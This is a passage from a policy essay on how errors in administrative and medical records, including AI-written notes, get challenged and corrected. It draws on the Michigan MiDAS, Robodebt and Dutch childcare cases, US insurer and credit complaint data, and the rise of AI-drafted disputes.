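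A colleague of the original decision-maker should decide the case afresh from the corrected file, without seeing the false item or the first decision. This is better than asking the original decision-maker whether the false item mattered, as most people would like to think they would have reached the same decision anyway. If the two decisions differ, the organisation should change the first one and undo its effects as far as it can. Deciding a case again takes too much time to do for every minor decision, but it is reasonable for a refused benefit or a child protection plan.

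A claimant refused a benefit in January may not get the record corrected until June, long after the deadline to appeal. British benefit law lets officials revise a decision at any time if it resulted from an official error. That could help if the benefits department's own AI summary was wrong, but probably not if the error came from a hospital. A fairer rule would restart the appeal period for any decision that relied on the false item when the person learns of the correction.

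Some people will have gained from the error. If a false diagnosis helped someone qualify for a disability payment, reopening the decision could cost them money, and fear of having to repay would discourage others from reporting mistakes. An agency could reassess future payments without reclaiming money that the person received in good faith. But if a wrong code led Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, to overpay a healthcare provider, the provider must return the overpayment, generally within 60 days of identifying it.

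## How many errors individual challenges can catch

A person who challenges a record can supply facts the record holder would struggle to learn otherwise. A hospital can check a note against the recording, if it kept one, but the patient knows whether she has ever smoked. An auditor might need days to establish that a father was at work during a disputed home visit, which the father could explain in one phone call.

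Letting people object has value beyond accuracy. Lyons and colleagues treat the ability to contest significant decisions as a way to uphold people's dignity and autonomy. A woman whose chart wrongly calls her a drug user has good reason to want a hearing, even if the entry has no practical consequences for her.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide regulation that dominates recent American proposals. They model this right on due process, the principle that people deserve notice and a hearing before they lose something important. The paper also classifies procedures by whether they use precise rules or flexible standards, and by whether they emphasise process or substantive rights. By that classification, HIPAA mostly offers patients a process, whereas the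 US rule that a credit bureau must delete what it can't verify is closer to a right to a result.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors, which is the most important claim for oversight, and can save money in the long run. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) gives the example of Houston's school district, which used a statistical system to rate its teachers and dismissed some of them. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that teachers couldn't meaningfully challenge a dismissal, because the company behind the system kept its code and methods secret, a problem that affected every teacher the system rated.

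Lyons and colleagues warn that reviews of individual decisions may miss problems such as discriminatory bias, and suggest that audits may be better at finding them.

### Multiplying the chances

A challenge removes an error from every copy only if it gets through all the steps of correction. The share of errors that challenges correct is therefore a product of five probabilities:

share corrected = P(notice) × P(see the record) × P(pursue a correction) × P(proper investigation) × P(reach the copies)

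Each probability applies only to the errors that got through the step before it. "Pursue" covers both making the request and gathering the evidence. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation.

| Step | Chance of getting through | Errors remaining in the process, out of 1,000 | Share corrected if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.3 | 300 | 8.4% |
| See the record | 0.5 | 150 | 5.0% |
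| Pursue a correction | 0.4 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Proper investigation | 0.6 | 36 | 4.2% |
| Reach the copies | 0.7 | 25 | 3.6% |

None of these chances looks very low on its own, but multiplied together they mean that challenges correct only about 2.5% of errors. Even if people noticed every error, the share would rise only to 8.4%. For challenges to correct half of all errors, each of five equally reliable steps would have to work 87% of the time.

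As a rough real-world comparison, police granted four requests for removal from California's gang database in the year to September 2024, equal to about 1.5% of the estimated 270 faulty records.

The 8.4% is probably too high, because a change to one step affects the others. People who now notice errors unaided tend to be attentive or to have suffered some obvious harm. If a hospital alerted everyone, many of those who learned of an error only from the alert would have less at stake and be less likely to pursue a correction. AI tools that write complaints may help more people pursue corrections but leave investigators less time for each complaint.

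Some measures improve several steps at once. If a clinic sent every patient the finished note and the patients spotted every error, the first two chances would both rise to 1, and the share of errors corrected would rise to 16.8%. Real patients would miss some errors, especially omissions.

A low share of errors corrected can also understate the benefit of challenges. People are more likely to challenge a false diagnosis that could lose them their insurance than a misspelled street name, so challenges that correct 2.5% of errors may prevent much more than 2.5% of the harm. But this holds only for harm that people can recognise. A patient who never hears that her doctor would have ordered a test if her record had been correct won't know to challenge the error.

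### What a count of complaints can't show

Suppose two hospitals each receive 30 complaints a year about false items in AI-written notes. The first has 100 such items, and 30% of the patients affected complain. The second has 1,000, and 3% complain. Managers at both see the same number of complaints, and those at the second could easily conclude that their software works well. To tell the hospitals apart, someone would have to check a random sample of notes, including notes that nobody has complained about.

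A high success rate among challengers is just as hard to interpret. If 80% of the people who challenge a record win, most of the holder's records may be wrong. Or perhaps the process is so tiresome that only people with overwhelming proof attempt it, and nearly everyone else's record is correct.

### Appeals against US health insurers

US health insurers must publish figures on denials and appeals, which can be used to measure how many people challenge a decision. A denial isn't a false record, and many denials are correct. Insurers also normally tell people about a denial, which makes it much easier to notice than a hidden error.

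KFF, a US health policy research organisation, published the newest figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which analyses data for 2025. It covers prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer requires before some treatments. The largest insurers reversed 67% of the standard denials that patients or their doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. They reversed 47% in private Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

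Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so the latest appeal rates are from 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The 2025 analysis covers fewer insurers and only standard requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that insurers became stricter.

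Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of the 2024 denials. The share that deserved reversal could be anywhere from about 9%, if nobody who did not appeal had a good case, to about 98%, if all of them did. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but the appeal figures can't narrow the range.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong at first, because the original request may have lacked necessary documents, as KFF points out. Success rates also vary by insurer. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in 2025, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may encourage these plans to review the first appeal more carefully.

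People appeal far less often after they have received treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. KFF says insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its published counts give 63%. By those counts, appeals reversed roughly one in every 900 denials.

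That figure also leaves out some corrections. A doctor can file a new claim instead of appealing, and KFF's data would still count the original as denied. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials. The patients behind the other 99.7% therefore did not necessarily all lose money they were owed.

### Who gives up

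Administrative burden is the effort that people must put into dealing with an organisation. Research on it usually separates the work of learning what to do, the work of doing it, and the psychological strain, such as stress or shame. Any of these can stop someone who has already seen a false record from trying to get it corrected.

Many insured people don't know they can appeal. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, 40% of respondents believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew about this right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. About one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

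Others decide that an appeal would be pointless. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. When a platform removed their content, 230 of them appealed and 245 chose not to, some because they didn't know how and some because they didn't expect a response. Those who appealed often complained that they never heard back. A record holder that investigates complaints badly can therefore receive fewer of them in the future, and its managers may see the drop as good news.

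Cost, time and ignorance of legal rights also keep people from going to court. These barriers probably matter most for people on benefits, who may have to accuse an agency of a mistake while relying on it for next month's rent. People who are ill or struggle with official letters may give up sooner, even when the error in their record is worse. If a record holder fixes only the errors people complain about, those that remain will increasingly be in the records of people who find complaining hardest.

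### Michigan's fraud findings

Public benefits systems in Michigan and Australia each applied a faulty method to thousands of people. Their software followed fixed rules and had little in common with today's AI scribes, but both cases are unusually informative because officials later counted the errors that nobody had challenged.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. Until August 2015, the system could make a fraud finding without staff involvement. One common fault was that the agency spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show him earning $500 every week, including the weeks when he had truthfully reported no wages.

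This fault accounted for 72% of the reversals in a later review of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had finished just over half of that review when it published the figure.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, but in another 62,784 cases the person penalized for fraud had never appealed. When the agency reviewed these, it reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. The Small Business Association of Michigan puts the total at 43,928 reversals, about 70% of the unappealed cases.

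Even if all 4,955 appeals succeeded, they caught only about 10% of the findings that the state eventually reversed. The people affected had been accused of fraud and told to pay money, so they had a much stronger reason to respond than someone with a false line in a medical chart.

Michigan also offers a rare chance to compare people who challenged a decision with people who didn't. State auditors had found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The 92% success rate roughly matched the error rate among unappealed findings that the computer made alone, but not among those that an investigator had handled. Learning this required a review of the unappealed cases.

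A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

OPEN MINDS also reports that the agency's notices were so poor that people couldn't appeal in time. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An advocate told the station about people who took time off work and travelled to a hearing, then learned that the case had been dismissed.

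The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023) shows how long one challenge can take. A judge had concluded that Lillian Scott received notice of the fraud finding against her, so her appeal was late. The appeals court found too little evidence that she had received it and decided that she should get another 30 days to challenge the finding. The case then went to the state supreme court and back. In May 2023, almost eight years after the automatic findings stopped, she was still seeking to challenge hers.

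Judges who heard individual appeals had pointed out the data problem in many of their decisions, according to Government Technology, but the agency didn't check everyone else's case until it came under outside pressure. The US Department of Labor disallowed the wage averaging. After an early review of some cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of all of them, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The agency finished that review in August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS started, and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

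### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same mistake as Michigan. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and issued a debt notice if the result didn't match what the person had reported to the benefits agency. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been overpaid.

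Some people challenged their debts and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for benefit appeals, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in at least 424 cases.

The government neither appealed these decisions nor changed the scheme. An appeal would have moved a case to the tribunal's second tier, where the ruling would have become public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that staying silent shielded the department from bad publicity. The people who challenged their debts had identified exactly what was wrong, but the government treated each decision as applying only to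 that person's debt.

*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the agency's appeals branch told the commission she hadn't read the key 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, and searching for the word "averaging" would have left far fewer to read.

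The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. The class action and the policy change covered the people who had never appealed.

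In the Netherlands, individual appeals often failed. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or demanded large repayments over small mistakes. A risk model helped choose which applications to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. When parents challenged the demands for full repayment, the country's highest administrative court supported the tax authority. It changed its position only in October 2019, after journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents had exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

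A better notice or a simpler form would have done little for parents who lost because of how the courts read the law. In Australia, by contrast, claimants could win at the tribunal, but the agency applied each decision only to that claimant's case.

### What 168 legal cases show about evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides failed challenges to algorithmic decisions into five types. The table describes them with examples from administrative records.

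| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | A benefit stops, and the letter gives no reason |
| Explanation without evidence | A council cites a note about a threat but has deleted the recording |
| Evidence without a forum | A man can prove an entry false, but the holder has no appeal process |
| Forum without standards | A panel hears his appeal but can decide it however it likes |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits the error and leaves the file as it was |

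Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity and neglect the other four types. The criticism is fair, but all five types assume that the person knows about a decision. The taxonomy therefore omits people who don't know that a record exists, and they wouldn't appear in court cases either.

To see whether evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and benefits. Stewart counted a case as won if it ended in a judgment for the person, a settlement of at least $50,000, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. Among cases that had ended, people who obtained any evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), while those who obtained none won 1 of 11 (9%).

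How well the organisation explained its decision made little difference to whether people won. People with evidence won more than 90% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. The four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. Similarly, a clear account of what an AI-written note says doesn't help a patient prove that she never said what it records.

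The gap between 93% and 9% doesn't show that evidence would help other people as much. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, so many hopeless cases never reach court. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and describes the findings as diagnostic, not causal.

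The way Stewart sorted borderline cases may add to the gap. Stewart counted a borderline case as having partial access to evidence if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. People with strong cases are more likely to have something specific to say, so this rule could itself have put stronger cases in the partial-access group.

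Stewart also did all the coding alone. Stewart coded 50 cases again two weeks later, and the judgments about evidence matched in 47. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have sorted the cases differently. The paper's tables also give two different counts, 11 and 13, for the cases without evidence that had ended.

Many cases were also still open. Of the 28 cases without evidence, 17 had no outcome yet. If all 17 succeeded, the success rate for cases without evidence would be 64% instead of 9%. If all 31 open cases with evidence failed, the success rate for cases with evidence would be 72%. Even if both happened, people with evidence would do better, but by only eight percentage points.

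Evidence isn't always enough to win a challenge. In six cases about online platforms, people could examine the algorithms in detail but still lost. Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The Dutch parents also faced a legal rule that better evidence couldn't overcome.

Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs. A 58-year-old job applicant, for example, could change her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and see whether her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. If it did, the employer would have to justify the difference. This right could help someone with a disputed risk score, but it would do much less for a patient with a false sentence in a chart, who needs the recording or the first draft.

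### When one challenge fixes other people's records

The low share of errors that challenges correct matters less if one successful challenge leads the record holder to fix every record with the same error. In the invented example, 3.6% of errors are properly investigated. If one fault put the same error into 100 people's records, and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one proper investigation would be about 97%. A process that corrects very few errors can therefore still be good at detecting an error that many people share.

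Someone must then recognise that the same error affects other people's records. The Los Angeles mother's complaint about the gang database eventually led the state to block access to every entry from the city's police. The Dutch contact point for register errors traced several residents' letters to one mishandled boundary change. In both cases, somebody looked for the cause of the error instead of only correcting an individual record.

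This is harder with AI-written notes. Robodebt used the same formula for everyone, so a ruling against it applied to every debt. An AI scribe that invents drug use in one letter may write the next thousand correctly, and correcting that letter doesn't show which others are false. Some AI errors share a cause, such as a faulty template or a software update. But if 50 clinics use the same scribe and each receives one complaint, every clinic may think the mistake was a one-off.

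The record holder must also have a reason to act on what it learns. The Australian government could ignore hundreds of tribunal decisions because none bound it beyond the case at hand. It changed course when it faced a Federal Court case and a class action on behalf of everyone affected. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for groups to have their own right to contest AI systems, so that a remedy needn't depend on how many individuals complain.

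Political pressure can work even without evidence from inside the system. Stewart's collection includes only one case that succeeded without such evidence. California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits over suspected fraud, and public outcry and pressure from legislators got the lockouts reversed. But that depended on many people losing money at the same time and recognising that others had the same problem. This is unlikely when false sentences are scattered through files that few people read.

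Reform can also leave existing errors in place. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but earlier findings against people who had never appealed remained until the agency reviewed the old cases.

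## Disputes written with AI and the capacity to handle them

Free chatbots could help many people who have seen a false record but would otherwise give up on correcting it. Suppose a mother in England makes an access request and receives a 600-page file from the council. She can give the file to an AI assistant along with her hospital letters, calendar and text messages, and ask it to find every statement in the file that conflicts with her own records. The assistant might find that page 412 says she missed a home visit on a day when she was in hospital. It can also list places where the file contradicts itself, point out her right to rectification, draft a short request and remind her when the council's deadline passes.

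People who struggle with official letters probably gain the most from AI. Local Government Lawyer points out that it can help those who had difficulty writing a formal complaint. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a German court for benefit disputes, describes people who use AI because they face a language barrier or because few lawyers specialise in this field.

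American court data suggest that AI is bringing new people into the courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before generative AI became widely available to 16.9% afterwards. In the types of case where the share rose especially sharply, a net 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, and first-time filers were overrepresented among them. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), non-prisoner cases involving people without a lawyer grew by 62% between 2019 and 2025, while cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. These figures don't measure whether more people without a lawyer win.

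### What an assistant can find in a file

Tests on clinical notes give some idea of how well AI finds errors in records. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), two older OpenAI models were shown ten similar examples and then correctly judged whether a note contained a mistake 72% to 76% of the time. They identified the faulty sentence somewhat less often. Newer models may well do better. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) reports that better instructions improved the results of both GPT-5 and Qwen3, an open model that people can run on their own computers.

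The models in these tests had no patient to ask. "The patient has type 2 diabetes" is an ordinary sentence in a medical note, and an assistant has no reason to question it unless the patient says it is false or supplies a conflicting document. The most useful assistant may be one that goes through the file and asks the patient about each factual claim in plain language.

Privacy is a drawback of writing disputes with AI. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation* warns that online models are often unsuitable for medical text, and a social care file also contains information about children, relatives and neighbours. A model that runs on the person's own computer avoids sending their data to a company, but many people don't have a computer that can run a good one.

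An AI assistant can't help people find errors in a file they never obtain. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that asylum seekers in the UK can correct the record of their interview, but are never told about or shown the AI summary that the decision-maker reads. The Home Office checked 203 of these summaries, and 45 failed. An applicant could use AI to check every line of the interview record and still have no chance to object to a false sentence in the summary.

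In the previous section's invented example, challenges corrected about 2.5% of errors. If AI help meant that everyone who noticed an error obtained the record and pursued the correction, the share would rise to 12.6%. Most errors would remain uncorrected because nobody had noticed them. The increase also assumes that the record holder would investigate the extra disputes as carefully as it did before.

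### When the assistant makes things up

AI advice can also harm a valid claim. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, a German judges' association, warns in *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) that chatbots advise people to ask a court for an urgent order before they have applied to the job centre. The chatbots also often fail to mention that people must formally register as unemployed before receiving unemployment benefit. A person entitled to the money can lose weeks by following such advice.

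Some people also trust the chatbot more than the judge. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the higher social court of the German state of Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht), says that people answer a court's questions late and incompletely, with another long AI-written text containing new false references. These filings often misstate the facts.

The same thing can happen in a dispute about a record. Suppose a patient asks a clinic to remove a false diabetes diagnosis, and her AI assistant adds that she "repeatedly" complained about it last year. The clinic's log shows she never did. Her blood test still proves the diagnosis is wrong, but a busy employee now has a reason to doubt everything she sent.

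A short request with one supporting document leaves little room for such mistakes. In *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, the ICO, the UK regulator, suggests wording for public bodies' websites that asks people to check that an AI-drafted request reflects what they need. ntv's *Sags doch einfach!* ("Just say it!", 2026) reports that Jens Blüggel, who heads the higher social court in North Rhine-Westphalia, similarly asks people to keep applications simple.

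### Are AI-written requests overwhelming public bodies?

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs that AI is overloading public services in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 candidate services suggested by an AI system. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, the number or complexity of requests had changed, and an official or reputable outside source had linked the change to AI. An AI pipeline gathered the evidence, and a person reviewed every case.

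The final set contained 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with some overlap. In almost all cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves, so AI agents that fill in and submit claims on their own don't yet explain the surges.

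The study can't show that AI caused these surges. Requests also rise when a government changes its policies or the economy weakens, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time. The study also leaves out services where people use AI heavily but nothing has changed, so it can't show how common surges are.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in so many countries and services are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. This is a fair point about longer letters, since staff can see invented court rulings for themselves. The argument is weaker for the number of requests, because an agency that makes worse decisions also receives more complaints, and its managers would presumably rather blame chatbots than the agency's decisions.

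This caution applies to the study's example from Germany, a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 that some social courts largely attribute to AI. According to the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, the 55% refers only to urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia. Ordinary claims there rose by 9.3%, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The state's social courts received 4,888 urgent applications in 2024, down from 8,569 in 2016, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). A 55% rise would bring urgent applications to about 7,600, still below the 2016 figure, and the total caseload would have grown by about 13%.

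The Duisburg court, in the same state, had a similar year. Its urgent applications rose from 705 to 1,080, mostly in the second half of 2025, and the court thinks AI was a major reason. But it also reports that a regional authority changed its approval practice for assistants for children in daycare, which led to disputes that were mostly urgent cases. The court finished fewer cases than in 2024 and its backlog grew by 4.4%, though the average ordinary claim took 13.7 months, down from 14.8.

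In Hesse, new cases rose by almost 20% in 2025. The court attributes the rise to a strained economy and higher living costs, and blames AI only for making individual cases more work. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports figures from German welfare and lawyers' groups that suggest another cause. From January to July 2026, urgent court cases against job centres across Germany were up 125% on the year before, and one of the groups says job centres now decide more harshly. About a third of the court claims against job centres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, so many claimants had a good case, whether or not AI wrote their letters.

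British evidence is thinner. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported in November 2026 that complaints to public bodies had grown sharply in number and length, and that many public servants blamed chatbots. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaint bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. Slaughter and May's *AI generated DSARs* says that AI is also making GDPR access requests more numerous and complex. If so, people may have to wait longer to see their records and look for errors.

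### Five million credit complaints

The largest documented surge is in US credit reporting. The CFPB says it received about 150,000 complaints about credit or consumer reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. Figures in the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) imply a 2025 total of about 4.8 million. By either count, complaints have increased more than thirtyfold.

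The CFPB gives several overlapping explanations. Credit repair companies use its complaint portal as part of their business, influencers urge their followers to complain, AI tools act for individuals, and new firms try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate entries. The agency doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Credit repair companies were sending bureaus large numbers of template letters before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

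Consumer advocates reply that the complaints reflect real inaccuracies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The new complaints could be accurate even though errors surely didn't increase thirtyfold in six years. In the FTC's study, about one in five volunteers had an error that a bureau agreed to change. If the same is true of all American adults, tens of millions of people have grounds to complain, and most never did. If complaints were easier to make, more of these people would file them, but so would more people disputing debts they really owe.

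In February 2026, the CFPB began warning people not to submit a credit reporting complaint unless they have already disputed the item with the credit bureau. People must also agree to statements about their eligibility. The warnings appear even when the complaint is about a mortgage or a debt collector. Anyone who creates an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency also plans to check postal addresses.

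The consumer groups object that the law creating the CFPB doesn't require people to go to a credit bureau first, and that the notices will scare off people with valid complaints. They also warn that state authorities would lose an early sign of wider problems. The CFPB answers that abuse of the portal delays legitimate complaints.

Going to the bureau first does help, because a direct dispute triggers the bureau's legal duty to investigate. Rebecca Sheppard, the accountant whose file listed her ex-husband's student loan, disputed it twice before she complained, so the new rule wouldn't have blocked her complaint.

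The CFPB is also considering letting a bureau return a complaint if the person hadn't disputed the item first. If a bureau wrongly rejects a person's dispute as coming from someone else, as TransUnion apparently did with one of Sheppard's, it could then treat the person's complaint about the item as premature.

### What different responses do to a true claim

More disputes can lead to fewer corrections if staff numbers stay the same. Suppose a record holder has 1,000 staff hours a year for 1,000 disputes, half of them valid. With an hour for each, staff correct 60% of the valid ones, or 300 errors. People then start writing disputes with AI, and valid disputes double to 1,000 while invalid ones rise from 500 to 3,000. Staff now have 15 minutes for each dispute, and if they correct only 25% of the valid ones, they fix 250 errors. These numbers are invented, but they show why record holders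 can't just accept more disputes without changing how they handle them.

| Response | Person with a true claim | Mass or careless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | May give up if poor, or if the error seems minor | Fewer, but no shorter |
| Length limit | Loses little if evidence doesn't count towards the limit | Shorter, but no fewer |
| Identity check | May fail without a phone, or if the record has the wrong details | Harder to send in someone else's name |
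| Structured form | Gets a faster answer if the form fits the problem | Easier to sort and compare |
| More staff | Gets a proper investigation | No fewer |
| AI triage | Gets a faster answer, or a wrong rejection | Faster to process |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Germany may soon try them. Social court cases are free for people claiming benefits, and the Hesse court argues that this leads some to pursue hopeless or absurd claims. It suggests charging fees, with legal aid for those who can't afford them. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reported in November that a fee was planned. But applying for legal aid means filling in another form, and someone unsure whether a false note will ever matter may not bother. The GDPR also bars record holders from charging for ordinary correction requests.

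A length limit is much gentler on people who dispute a record, because most disputes concern a few sentences and the AI tools that produce long letters can also shorten them. In one German case that Schmitz and colleagues describe, some letters ran to over 4,000 pages, too many for any judge to read carefully.

A structured form can work even better if it asks for the disputed sentence, the reason it is wrong, the proposed correction and the evidence. It also needs a free-text box, because the preset descriptions Equifax offered online left out most kinds of dispute.

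Extra staff help people with true claims the most, but they cost money and take time to train. The social courts in Hesse had 82 judges' posts in 2025, the same as the year before, despite the jump in cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments under pressure to choose fees and other obstacles because these work fastest. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that such obstacles would bring back the hidden rationing that once came from the effort of making a claim.

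A more ambitious option is to stop making people write claims at all. Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, suggests that government should use what it already knows to make people an offer and ask them to say if the offer is wrong. This would also show people some of the data behind a decision. But the approach needs rules that a computer can apply, and it would suit a tax return better than a social worker's account of a family.

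### When AI screens disputes about AI-written records

In 21 of the 84 cases, public bodies responded to the surge by introducing their own AI tools. The Hesse court would like software that summarises the essential facts of long filings and checks whether the rulings they cite exist. Checking citations is fairly safe because a judge can verify the result in a minute. Summarising is riskier because a dispute about a record may depend on one date in an attached letter, and a summary that omits that date makes a strong claim look weak.

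The risk grows if the tool judges who is right. Suppose a transcript is unclear about whether a patient or her husband takes an anxiety medication, and an AI scribe writes that she does. She objects, and the clinic gives her complaint and the transcript to a tool built on the same model. The tool may misread the transcript in the same way and report that the note is correct.

A record holder might give less attention to disputes that look AI-written. This would also be unfair, because people with a language barrier or no lawyer have good reason to use AI, and a letter's style is weak evidence of whether the disputed sentence in the record is true.

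A safer system would let AI sort disputes, find the relevant documents and group complaints about the same error, but leave every rejection to a person with access to the original source. Staff should also recheck a random sample of the disputes that the tool ranked as weak. Letting AI approve corrections by itself would save more time, but people can also use AI to forge evidence, as some in Brazil have done with medical certificates to claim disability benefits. Automatic approval makes sense only when the record holder can confirm the correction independently, for example by matching a disputed date of birth against the civil register.

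## What record holders can do without waiting for a complaint

Article 5 of the GDPR requires record holders to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, whether or not anyone has complained. It does not specify what those steps are or how many records to check. A hospital that corrects records only after complaints will miss errors that patients never notice, so its staff have to look for them.

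The table lists the main measures in the order a record holder would use them.

| Measure | Main cost | Privacy risk | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the holder's own cases | Staff time | Testers hear real conversations | The software changes after the test |
| Mark AI-written text | Very low | Very low | The label disappears when someone copies the text |
| Keep recordings and first drafts | Security | High for audio, lower for drafts | Deletion before anyone needs them |
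| Link each statement to its source | Software and checking time | More staff see the source | The linked passage doesn't support the statement |
| Ask the person to confirm the entry | A minute or more per entry | Someone else reads the message | People approve without reading |
| Sample signed records | Trained checkers | Checkers open private files | The sample is too small, or checkers miss errors |
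| Search for a known fault and correct it in bulk | Investigation and review | Staff open many files | The correction removes true entries |
| Tell the people affected | Letters and follow-up calls | The letter reveals something sensitive | The letter is too vague to act on |

### Testing before use

A tool can be on an official list without having been thoroughly tested. NHS England, which leads England's health service, keeps a registry of companies that sell AI scribes, but the companies certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their applications are complete. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province had approved scribes with poor accuracy scores, and recommended a minimum accuracy score and live demonstrations for evaluators. The province's procurement agency accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and part of the fifth.

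Even a well-run central test can't show how well a tool works with a particular council's templates, accents and interpreters. To test this, a council could record 200 of its own assessment meetings, with everyone's consent, and include extra meetings with interpreters or several speakers. Social workers who weren't present would listen to each recording and list what the note should contain before seeing the AI's draft, because a fluent draft makes it harder to think of what is missing.

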